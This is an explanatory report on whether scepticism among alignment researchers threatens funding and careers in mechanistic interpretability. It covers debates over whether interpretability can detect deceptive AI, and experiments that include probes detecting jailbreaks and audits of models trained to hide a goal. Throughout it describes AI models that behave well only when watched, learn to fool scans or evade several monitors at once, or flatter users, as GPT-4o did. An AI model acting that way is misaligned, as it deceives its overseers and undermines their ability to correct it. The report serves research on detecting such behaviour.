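# Does alignment researchers' scepticism threaten funding and careers in mechanistic interpretability?

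## What is the worry, and whom does it concern?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. A neural network learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and the engineers who train one usually cannot say how it arrives at a given answer. Researchers read the numbers inside the network, work out what parts of the computation do, and test their explanations by changing those parts. The name came into use in 2020 and now covers both the research and the community that grew up around it.

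Many members of that community, and much of their money, came from circles that fear a catastrophe from advanced AI and hoped that understanding how it works internally would help prevent one. Some people in those circles doubt that it will. In October 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe warned in *Mechanistic?* that opinion there might turn against the field and that money might leave as well. Saphra, then at Harvard, and Wiegreffe, then at the Allen Institute for AI, both came from an older academic tradition of studying language models.

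### What researchers do inside a network

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers at every layer, called activations, which change with every input. The model's weights stay fixed after training and determine how each layer turns one list into the next. Anyone who has the model's files can read all of these numbers, but working out what they mean is hard.

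Researchers first hoped that each artificial neuron, one entry in such a list, would stand for one concept, but many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. In a three-neuron toy example on the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A thousand neurons would give 499,500 such pairs. But if all three neurons in the example fire, nobody can tell "cat" and "chair" from "cat" and "bread", so the scheme works only when few concepts are active at once.

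Researchers therefore shifted from studying neurons to studying features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, in the simplest case a direction, that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects the model's behaviour.

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together carry out part of a model's computation. The standard small example involves induction heads. Given the string A B A B A, a language model will predict B, relying largely on two attention heads in different layers. Attention heads are components that move information from one position in the text to another. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the steps for a model with two layers and one head in each. The first head copies into each position the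 token just before it, so B's position now also records that A came before it. The second head starts from the latest A, attends to the position with the matching information, and retrieves B. A single layer could not do this, because nothing at B's position initially links it to A.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic went further in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), arguing that induction heads play a major part in large models' general ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt, well beyond literal copying. But even this favourite example is a partial explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a complete account from input to output would also have to show how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to B to predicting it.

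Three tools come up often in the dispute over the field's value. One is the probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects activations from texts that do and do not involve, say, cats, and fits a line or plane that separates the two groups. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it.

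A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They replace the activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to take the average activation on requests the model refuses and subtract the average on requests it accepts. If adding v makes the model refuse more, the direction has some causal influence on refusal, even if the rest of the mechanism is unclear.

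A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of a very large set. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations accurately while keeping most features at zero. The reason for keeping most features at zero comes from the toy example above, where concepts can overlap harmlessly only if few are active together. Researchers don't have to specify the concepts in advance, and they have extracted millions of features this way. A person or another language model must then look at the texts that activate each feature and guess what it represents.

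*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Reverse engineering breaks the network into parts, describes what they do and then checks the descriptions. Concept-based work starts with an existing human concept and looks for it in the network. Researchers use sparse autoencoders mostly for reverse engineering, and they use probes for concept-based work. A funder could easily lose faith in one approach and keep paying for the other, so "support for interpretability" is too broad a category to track.

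### The people involved

Chris Olah coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of posts between March 2020 and April 2021 by OpenAI researchers studying networks that classify images. Many of his colleagues distrusted saliency maps, which highlight the pixels behind a network's decision, and Olah wanted to set the work apart from them. Members of the group then moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models.

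The newcomers who followed them often had no background in language research, and some had none in machine learning. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many came because of the argument that language models posed an existential risk which deeper understanding could reduce. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, became one of the main ways into the field.

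Academics in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, had started earlier, and by 2016 they were publishing analyses of the linguistic structure inside neural networks. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the main computational linguistics conference added a track on the subject in 2020. This tradition, called NLP interpretability, supplied the early work on probing language models. Its members have since quarrelled with the newer mechanistic interpretability community over credit and citation.

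The alignment community consists of researchers, funders and forum writers whose main aim is to prevent catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning systems that competently pursue goals their developers did not intend. They support interpretability, but also other approaches such as training models to behave well and black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning.

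Many people belong to more than one of these groups. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by how their lead authors entered the field, because methods no longer distinguish the communities. Sharkey and colleagues include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and safety non-profits such as FAR AI, as well as academics from MIT, Harvard and Tel Aviv University. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, compiled their views on behalf of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Saphra also contributed to the survey by Barez and colleagues, as did Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now works on AI safety. Anthropic's *Research* page lists alignment and interpretability as separate teams, but describes the interpretability team's work "as a foundation for AI safety".

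Interpretability researchers who publish together don't always share the same motives. A linguist may study a language model to learn how it represents grammar, and Barez and colleagues count curiosity and the discovery of new knowledge among the reasons to do such work. That researcher can justify the work without any argument about catastrophe. Someone who came through MATS to reduce extinction risk, and who lives on a grant given for that purpose, depends on such an argument for both her motivation and her income.

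The worry also concerns the academics, because many have adopted the newer community's name. In its strict technical sense, "mechanistic" describes research that establishes causal mechanisms, but it is also used loosely for any research on a model's internals. Saphra and Wiegreffe add two cultural senses, which are work by members of the newer community and, by now, all interpretability research. They attribute the last sense partly to incentives. Students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, had given millions in grants for mechanistic work.

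### The warning of 2024

Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that many mechanistic interpretability researchers also belong to the alignment community, where some question the field's value. They write that if the consensus there turns away from the field, many current researchers may leave and "some generous resources could disappear", while others will probably continue to pursue the aims that the two interpretability communities share. This passage takes up only a few lines at the end of a paper that is mostly about the word "mechanistic".

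They cite three LessWrong posts from 2023 for the doubts. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* is a discussion between Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and two others. Nicholas / Heather Kross wrote *Why and when interpretability work is dangerous*, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Nanda is one of the best-known researchers in mechanistic interpretability, so the questioning came partly from inside the field.

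The warning is weak as a forecast because it gives no date, probability or sum of money. Its purpose is to persuade two communities to work together before they need to. It also puts two different losses in one sentence. Researchers may choose to leave because the critics convince them that other work is more useful, or they may lose their posts because the critics convince their funders, even if they still believe in the work themselves. Either loss can shrink the field, but only the second threatens careers in the ordinary sense.

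For scepticism to cost researchers their living, four things have to happen in turn:

1. Doubts spread from a few forum posts to a large part of the alignment community. Surveys can show this, and so can what leading researchers write about their own field. Some of it has plainly happened. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". But opinion moves both ways: Astral Codex Ten recalls high spirits in 2023, confusion and misery in 2024 and 2025, and then a return of excitement.
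2. The people who control money and posts come to share the doubts. They include grant-makers at foundations, research managers at AI companies and the selectors for training programmes, and they need not think as forum writers do. The evidence here is their stated priorities and their calls for proposals.
3. They cut support. A funder may think a line of research unlikely to succeed and still pay for it, because success would be worth a great deal or because the alternatives look no better. Budgets, grants and job advertisements are better evidence at this stage than anything a funder says.
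4. Nobody else fills the gap. Companies might do so for commercial reasons, and so might governments, universities or science funders with no special interest in catastrophe.

A chain like this is weaker than it seems. If each of the four links had, say, a 70 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, all four would hold about 24 per cent of the time. Funding can also fall for reasons unrelated to scepticism, such as a donor's stock market losses, so a shrinking budget supports the warning only if doubts about interpretability helped to shrink it.

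### What could happen to a researcher

"Losing support" can mean several things. For a researcher who trains sparse autoencoders on a grant from a foundation that worries about catastrophic risk, the most obvious bad outcome is that the grant ends and she finds no other funding.

She might instead keep her salary but be moved to another problem, for example from cataloguing features to building a probe that flags deception. Teams at leading companies have already made broadly similar changes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, describes the change at Google DeepMind, and Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes the one at Anthropic. Whether such a move harms her depends on what she wanted from the job.

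A researcher can change what she calls her work without changing her pay or her experiments. Some academics easily made such a change when they began to call their work mechanistic, which made the term more common. If the term went out of fashion, they could drop it within a year. The number of papers or job advertisements containing it would then fall sharply, although nobody had stopped working. Such counts therefore need checking against the work people do.

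Finally, a company, a government agency or a university may take over a researcher's funding when the foundation withdraws, perhaps with hardly a break in her work. The new funder will have its own conditions. A company may restrict what she can publish, and a university may require her to teach.

These outcomes can combine, and they affect researchers differently. A researcher who builds probes can move into monitoring deployed models and still use most of her skills. One who set out to reverse-engineer a whole network may keep her job but lose the research programme that brought her into the field.

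## Why do some alignment researchers doubt that interpretability reduces catastrophic risk?

The case for interpretability as a safety measure starts with the limits of testing. Suppose one model is honest and another has learned to behave well whenever it might be observed. Both could give the same answers on every test their developers run, and no set of tests covers everything a model will encounter after release. Someone who could read their internal computations might still be able to tell the two models apart.

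Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He compared asking a model about its intentions to asking a man whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it would be foolish to rely on it. He wrote that nobody yet had solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in realistic settings, and he thought interpretability was the most likely way to get it. He also hoped interpretability would let developers block jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) as a class instead of one at a time.

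Amodei ultimately wants a "brain scan" that has a high chance of detecting a model's tendency to lie or seek power, or flaws in its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, much as a doctor orders an MRI before and after treatment. They would have to avoid rewarding the model for good scan results, because it may then learn to pass the scan while keeping the faults the scan is meant to detect.

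Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei would bet strongly on a true MRI for AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, these systems could arrive years before the MRI, which is why he wants many more people to join the field now.

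Amodei admits that finding features and circuits doesn't reduce any risk by itself. He writes that someone could fairly ask "So what?" even if researchers had a complete catalogue of them. His critics ask the same question, and most think the answers so far are poor.

### Do the theories of impact hold up?

A theory of impact explains, step by step, how a line of research would reduce a risk. Neel Nanda had listed twenty for interpretability. In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, attacked nearly all of them in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. His main complaint is that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it.

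Nanda suggested that interpretability might help people predict what future models will do. He cited induction heads, which form suddenly during training and so show that a model can gain an ability quickly. Segerie answers that researchers could see this jump from ordinary measurements. They tracked the model's errors during training and tested whether it could copy a random string. Looking inside the model added only that induction heads appeared at the same time.

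Deception matters more because it is the main reason for doing interpretability research. The most ambitious plan, enumerative safety, is to list every feature in a model and check whether any are dangerous. Segerie thinks this is hopeless because danger isn't a property of single features. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may mean only that the model can recognise a gun. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, might consist of ordinary features, such as those representing the date, the location and the user's current needs, and removing them would make the product worse.

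Segerie also borrows an argument from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic. A deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when someone scans it, just as a factory cleaning robot may have no plan for being in a jungle. It may behave well because doing so is to its advantage while an overseer is around. Hubinger had sorted interpretability tools into eight levels, of which only the top two would help against deception. Segerie estimated that the field had reached level two.

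He would still worry even if interpretability succeeded completely. He points out that people fully understand atomic bombs, and that this doesn't make the bombs any less dangerous.

In one of the best replies, a commenter said that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Segerie replied that this argument would justify any research at all. He is right that these analogies don't help a donor choose between interpretability and something else, but they do show that a short list of applications is weak evidence against a young science.

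A Google DeepMind researcher described the company's interpretability work as a bet on new tools that alignment methods could later use. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. A debater might cite what was happening inside its opponent as well as what its opponent said. The researcher also pointed out that two of Segerie's complaints apply to almost any attempt to build aligned models. Better methods can help people who only want more powerful AI, and a model trained to pass a safety check may learn to fool it. Anyone who finds these complaints decisive should oppose most alignment research. Segerie partly agreed. He thought governance mattered more than most alignment work, and he had picked interpretability as a comparatively narrow target for practising his writing.

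Their disagreement is therefore partly about whether governments and companies can slow AI down. Researchers who think a slowdown is possible will want more people working on it, while those who think it isn't will want every available technical safeguard, even a doubtful one.

About a year later, Segerie had softened his view. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, he no longer thought auditing models for deception was quite out of reach, and he accepted that enumerative safety might succeed one day. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that outperformed older methods at a practical task on a realistic model. He also proposed a hard case for enumeration, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. He expects that a sparse autoencoder trained on text without the trigger would reveal no feature for deception.

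His argument against enumeration applies only to ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a network completely or almost completely. The complaint that people could do better without interpretability also applies to probes and steering vectors, and only experiments can settle it.

### How much of a model do the explanations cover?

In the 2023 discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research said that current attempts to reverse engineer models from the bottom up explained little of what went on inside them in the cases that matter. He added that new fields are hard to judge and that recent results with sparse autoencoders had made him somewhat more hopeful.

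Researchers can roughly measure how much of a model's behaviour an explanation covers by scrambling every computation that should be irrelevant under that explanation and seeing how well the model still performs. Segerie cites a study of induction heads in a model with only two layers. After revising their explanation four times, the researchers recovered 86 per cent of the performance, and they still didn't expect to reach an account that a person could fully understand.

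Figures like this can make an explanation look more complete than it is. Much of any text is easy to predict, so a small, weak model already achieves much of a large model's accuracy. An explanation that recovers most of the large model's performance might therefore cover only what the small model can also do, and leave out all the abilities that make the large model worrying.

How much this matters depends on whether safety requires a nearly complete explanation. One reader of the Greenblatt discussion guessed that most researchers in the field don't think it does, and Greenblatt had listed ways a partial explanation might help. Debugging is a plausible one. If a model keeps putting security holes into important code, a partial explanation may suggest a cause that nobody had considered. Researchers can then test that suggestion by other means, so the explanation doesn't have to be complete,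 or even very reliable, to be useful.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood and took part in the 2023 discussion, was still sceptical in 2025. In the comments on Nanda's post that year, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Shlegeris agreed in principle but thought the field was nowhere near that level of understanding. He estimated that the best explanations account for about 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of a model that they address. Nanda doubted that the plan would work even in principle, because when a sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations, unwanted information could remain in the exact strengths of the features, or in features that don't quite mean what their labels suggest.

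Shlegeris added that developers need to do more than detect scheming. They may have to convince others that a model is scheming, and he doubted that evidence from activations would persuade anyone. They may also want to safely use a model that they already know is scheming, and he didn't see how interpretability would help much with that. These objections apply beyond reverse engineering, because even developers with a highly accurate deception probe might fail to convince outsiders and would still have to control the model.

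### Could it make AI more dangerous?

The first two objections are that interpretability may be a waste of effort. In a 2023 essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, Nicholas / Heather Kross argued that it could do harm. Kross defines interpretability work as dangerous when it makes AI systems more capable without bringing them closer to human goals. For Kross, the main danger is understanding a system without being able to control it, just as a passenger in a self-driving car about to hit a wall gains nothing from a better estimate of the angle of impact.

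Kross imagines a laboratory that works only on interpretability. If it publishes its findings, every AI developer can use them to build stronger models. If it shares them only with a few trusted companies, they will probably do the same. If it keeps them secret, it has wasted alignment donors' money. Kross grants that a careful organisation might avoid these problems, and considers work that helps people steer models less dangerous.

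Segerie argued that new interpretability insights will tend to improve capabilities before safety, because engineers can easily measure whether a model has become faster or more accurate, but nobody has a clear measure of whether it has become safer. His examples included better architectures that drew on the study of induction heads.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, lists some of the same cases as successes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He is answering people who say that interpretability never improves anything. He points out that research on induction heads led to better designs for a rival family of language models, and that research on how models track each token's position helped make it possible for them to handle very long texts. Kross would presumably count all of this as harm. Defending the field by its contributions to engineering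 may therefore reassure a university department but alarm a donor who fears catastrophe.

The evidence for serious harm is thin, though. Kross argued that if interpretability were safe, companies would quickly adopt its methods to make their most important models safer, and the pace of AI progress wouldn't change. Kross saw few signs of such adoption or of faster progress, and concluded that companies mostly ignored the work or got little use from it. Segerie later decided that he had probably been wrong about the danger. He wrote that interpretability had not significantly boosted capabilities, although he wouldn't be very surprised if it one day made possible a far more efficient kind of AI.

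The worry applies in principle to all research on model internals. It applies most to ambitious interpretability, which seeks understanding before anyone knows how to use it, and least to steering vectors, which are designed to change what a model does. Some people still hold this worry. For example, a commenter on Nanda's 2025 post feared that AI systems would use automated interpretability to improve their own internals.

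### Are neural networks too complex to reduce to parts?

In May 2025, a month after Amodei's essay, Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott directly attacked its hopes for interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that neural networks, like the weather and the brain, are complex systems whose behaviour emerges from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over another. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect a neater explanation of a similarly complex network.

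Sceptics also argue that advanced models are too large for a short explanation to capture. The weights of such a model fill terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of at least a billion. If that were possible, engineers could presumably build a vastly smaller model that did the same job. A short explanation leaves out the many rare cases that no simple rule covers, and sceptics think a model is most likely to go wrong in those cases.

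This argument is strong against a short explanation of an entire model, but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour. A physiologist can explain in a paragraph how insulin lowers blood sugar, though not how the whole body works. Some safety questions are about a single behaviour, such as whether a model has detected that it is being tested. The point about odd cases still applies to these smaller explanations, since the mechanism researchers find in ordinary examples may not be the one that operates in a strange one.

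Potts replies to the general argument by arguing that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on studying. Unlike neuroscientists, researchers can record every activation in a network and rerun it with a single change. Nanda describes an experiment in which a model is asked which sport Babe Ruth played while one chunk of the network receives the activations for Michael Jordan. If the answer switches from baseball to basketball, that chunk carries the relevant fact. But a commenter with experience in neuroscience warned against expecting too much from better access, because in their experience the field's deepest problems were conceptual and easier experiments would not remove them.

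Hendrycks and Hiscott support their theory by reviewing a decade of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. They conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". The list is less damaging than it looks because it includes saliency maps, a technique Olah had distinguished from his own work. Most of the other cases are fair. In one, DeepMind researchers spent months studying a single task in a 70-billion-parameter model, but the components they identified explained less when the task's format changed slightly.

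They criticise only bottom-up work. They recommend representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks helped to develop, in which researchers read and alter patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing circuits. Probes and steering vectors fit within this approach. A funder who took their advice would still be paying for research on model internals.

### Can it certify that a model isn't deceptive?

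Nanda's objection carries unusual weight because he had done as much as anyone to popularise the field and used to believe what he now criticises. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he considers the argument that only interpretability can show whether to trust a model, because a deceptive model can fake its words but not its thoughts. He agrees that tests of behaviour have deep flaws, but complains that people then forget to ask whether interpretability has flaws just as deep.

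Current tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their interpretations against. Models seem to contain a clean, readable structure alongside many half-learned rules and special cases. Neel Nanda guesses that anything as sophisticated as deception would be in the clean part, but he can't be sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

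It is harder to show that a model has no circuit for deception than to find one. Researchers who find one have learned something important. If they find none, either the model is honest or they have missed the circuit, and Nanda doesn't know whether they would need to understand 90 per cent of the model or 99.99 per cent to tell which.

He uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that any foreseeable method offers this against a system far cleverer than its overseers. His forecast excludes the possibility that large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research might achieve things he can't predict.

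Nanda concludes that developers should combine several imperfect safeguards. A probe takes very little compute to run, so it can monitor everything a model does and trigger a more compute-intensive check when it flags something. An interpretability tool can be less accurate than the other safeguards and still be useful, provided that it fails on different occasions. If each of three monitors missed one attempt in ten, and their failures were independent, all three would miss only one attempt in a thousand, which happens to match Nanda's figure for high reliability. But a model that is hiding on purpose will try to evade all three at once, so their failures would coincide and they would miss far more than one attempt in a thousand. This is one way to understand why Nanda expects layers of safeguards to help with the first powerful systems but doesn't trust them against a superintelligence.

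Some readers thought he asked too much of the field. One argued that a fairly capable and fairly well-aligned model will either help its makers align its successors or pretend to. Interpretability would then only need to show whether deception is high and rising or low and falling, which is much easier than certifying that there is none. The argument assumes that there is no stable middle ground, and this reader acknowledged that the problem becomes very hard if assumptions like this one fail. Another reader suspected that behavioural tests look good today only because researchers run them on models that nobody has polished to sound friendly. Companies put enormous effort into that polish, which could make a product's words a poorer guide to its internal state than a laboratory model's.

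Nanda kept revising his view during 2025. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in July, he said his hopes for the field had gone from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He no longer saw a way to fully reverse-engineer models in time, but he thought finding deceptive AI with medium reliability would be extremely helpful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that December, he presented his team's move to work that it could test on present-day models.

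Nanda's argument covers every method of looking inside a model, explicitly including probes. When a reader asked about a probe that had detected deception with over 95 per cent accuracy, he said he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99 per cent confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations. Yet of all the objections, this one gives funders the least reason to withdraw, because Nanda also explains why interpretability is worth funding even though he thinks it cannot provide a guarantee.

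### Does partial progress give false assurance?

A safeguard that catches some problems can still make people less safe if they take larger risks because they trust it. Segerie recalls spending five hours on the mathematics of induction heads and feeling an unearned sense of deep understanding. Kross feared that developers would use interpretability to fix shallow faults but not deep ones, and then trust the model more. The commenter with experience of neuroscience similarly feared that a company deciding whether to release a model might assume that its tools catch everything.

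Nanda gave Wiblin an example of how easily this can happen. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to have replaced one fact with another, because the model gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. Later work showed that the original fact was still there and that the new one was only overriding it. When a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". This mistake is harmless when the fact is about a monument, but a company that wrongly believed it had deleted knowledge of biological weapons from a model might release the weights to the public, and anyone who downloaded them could undo the suppression and recover that knowledge.

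Exaggerated claims about interpretability do more harm when they reach people who can't check them. Investors have told legislators that the black-box problem, not knowing how a model reaches its outputs, was solved. Amodei contradicted this in 2025 when he wrote that his own company, Anthropic, had no precise idea why its models make the choices they do. Segerie suspected that some safety research serves mainly to make building powerful AI look respectable, although he didn't think this was unique to interpretability. Researchers have argued about Anthropic in particular. One reader of *EIS XIII*, Stephen Casper's 2024 critique of the company's work on sparse autoencoders, called one of Casper's criticisms unfair but conceded that the team had made "maybe dubious claims" about what its work did for safety.

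A natural reply is that these objections apply to overselling any safety method. A company can draw false comfort just as easily from good results on behavioural tests, and no one proposes to abandon those. Amodei's rule against training on the scan addresses one form of the problem, and Nanda's stack of safeguards addresses another, because it never treats a single result as decisive. But such rules work only if companies follow them under commercial pressure, and a developer that has spent a fortune on a model and needs a reason to release it has a motive to read a doubtful scan as a clean one.

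### A defence from academia

Potts wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for a meeting that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organised in August 2025. He rejects most of the sceptical views he describes. For example, he answers the view that engineering can do without theory by arguing that epidemiologists need genetics and structural engineers need models of wind. But he largely accepts the criticism he calls the hardest-hitting, that interpretability isn't helping with AI safety.

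Potts gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals helped to detect or fix the problem. Potts writes that if interpretability had played a real part, he would have felt convinced that the field and AI safety belonged together. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and he would invest in interpretability for when such tests began to fail.

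He still considers interpretability critical work for AI and values what it offers to linguistics and cognitive science. He recommends, among other things, that the field "diversify away from AI safety". This is sensible advice for a professor, who can justify research by the knowledge it produces, but little use to someone funded to prevent a catastrophe.

By June 2026 Potts thought that opinion had turned too far against interpretability, as he explained in the notes to *Methodological disaster zone*, a comic rap about the quarrels between the field's schools. He had warned in 2024 that the field was settling on sparse autoencoders without evidence. He says most criticism of them carried little weight until influential insiders joined in, and opinion then reversed with irrational speed, as if carpenters had found that a jigsaw was good only for curves and given up carpentry. He also complains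 that people allowed about four years for reverse-engineering large models, when 40 or even 400 might be reasonable. That is too long for anyone who expects dangerous systems within a few years, and Potts concedes that smaller wins make more sense if the aim is safety. The Google DeepMind team's post of December 2025 argued mainly against complete reverse engineering, but he noticed that many people he knew came away more sceptical of interpretability as a whole.

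## What have the experiments shown about its usefulness for safety?

Experiments can test Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's main complaint, that people could get whatever they want from interpretability more easily by other means. Researchers try a task that matters for safety with a tool that reads a model's internals, then with the best simpler method they can find, and compare the results.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations while keeping few features active. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, team members write that this made their progress much slower than it could have been, because nobody knew what a given improvement on that measure was worth. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to distrust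 the measure, because a sparse autoencoder can evidently reconstruct its input fairly well from the wrong features. In tests on synthetic data whose true features the researchers knew, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same DeepMind team, published a comparison of plain probes with probes that use sparse autoencoder features. The task was to detect when a user was asking for help with something harmful, including when a jailbreak disguised the request. They expected sparse autoencoders to help because a plain probe can use every number in a model's activations, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few interpretable features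 should have less room for such mistakes and cope better with unfamiliar data.

They trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. Some of the harmful requests came with one of four jailbreaks. Some harmful-looking text came inside an innocent instruction, such as a request to count its words. For the test on unfamiliar data, they used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new innocent instructions. One of these instructions asked the model to repeat the text in capitals.

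The plain probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes on a single feature generally did much worse and fit even the training examples poorly. A probe on about 20 features did nearly as well as the plain one on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar data, where the team had predicted it would do better. Adapting the autoencoders to chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

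The team then trained plain probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations when tested on familiar data, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar data, so the autoencoders had discarded useful information. The researchers couldn't tell whether the autoencoders had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no single concept of that kind.

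The team points out that the comparison is slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders, which helped the researchers clean the data. While inspecting features, they noticed one that responded to question marks and realised that only their harmless examples contained questions, so they removed this clue and others like it. Otherwise, the plain probe would probably have learned to spot question marks and done worse on new data. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could uncover such flaws about as well. They had wanted the autoencoders to win, but their informal account, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, describes how an apparent advantage repeatedly disappeared when they searched harder for a strong alternative.

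Smith and colleagues called their own result disheartening but not enough to make them change course. They were persuaded by similar disappointments at other groups that had used sparse autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them. Anthropic researchers, however, found a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse, and another group found that features made better detectors of personal information, though not in English-only text. The DeepMind team concluded that the field had probably over-invested in sparse autoencoders and lowered the priority of its own work on them. It also referred readers to the *Open Problems* paper by Sharkey and colleagues for a longer list of the technique's faults.

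The winning method in this experiment also reads a model's internals, so hearing only that "interpretability lost" could easily mislead people. The method was so accurate, and used so little compute, that the team recommended it for monitoring. The main comparison was between two ways of reading activations, so it can't show whether either is better than asking a second language model to read the request.

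### Looking for a hidden goal

An experiment at Anthropic came closer to the problem that worries the alignment community. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

The language model's goal was to please the reward model, the program that scores its answers during training. Researchers first trained the language model on invented documents about an Oxford study, which had supposedly found that all reward models share 52 odd preferences. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the language model to act on 47 of the preferences and conceal why. To win, an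 investigator had to discover the motive behind these behaviours.

The result is good evidence that investigators can uncover an implanted motive that a model won't admit to. It is weaker evidence that they can read the motive from the model's internals, because they could look through a dataset that included the suspicious documents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that some solutions amounted to a fancy form of text search.

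A follow-up by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, which replaced the human teams with AI agents, supports this warning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. A developer auditing a real model may have no such documents to find, since nobody would have written down the bad goal before training.

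Four teams are also too few for a comparison of tools, and people who know the answer can't repeat the exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They instilled each behaviour with either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and trained the models not to confess with either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI agent then questioned each model with the help of one extra tool and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

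The agent won 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the target model. It used another language model to write many varied text fragments, had the target continue them outside its usual chat format, and gave the agent the results. Two similar black-box tools also raised the agent's win rate above 50 per cent.

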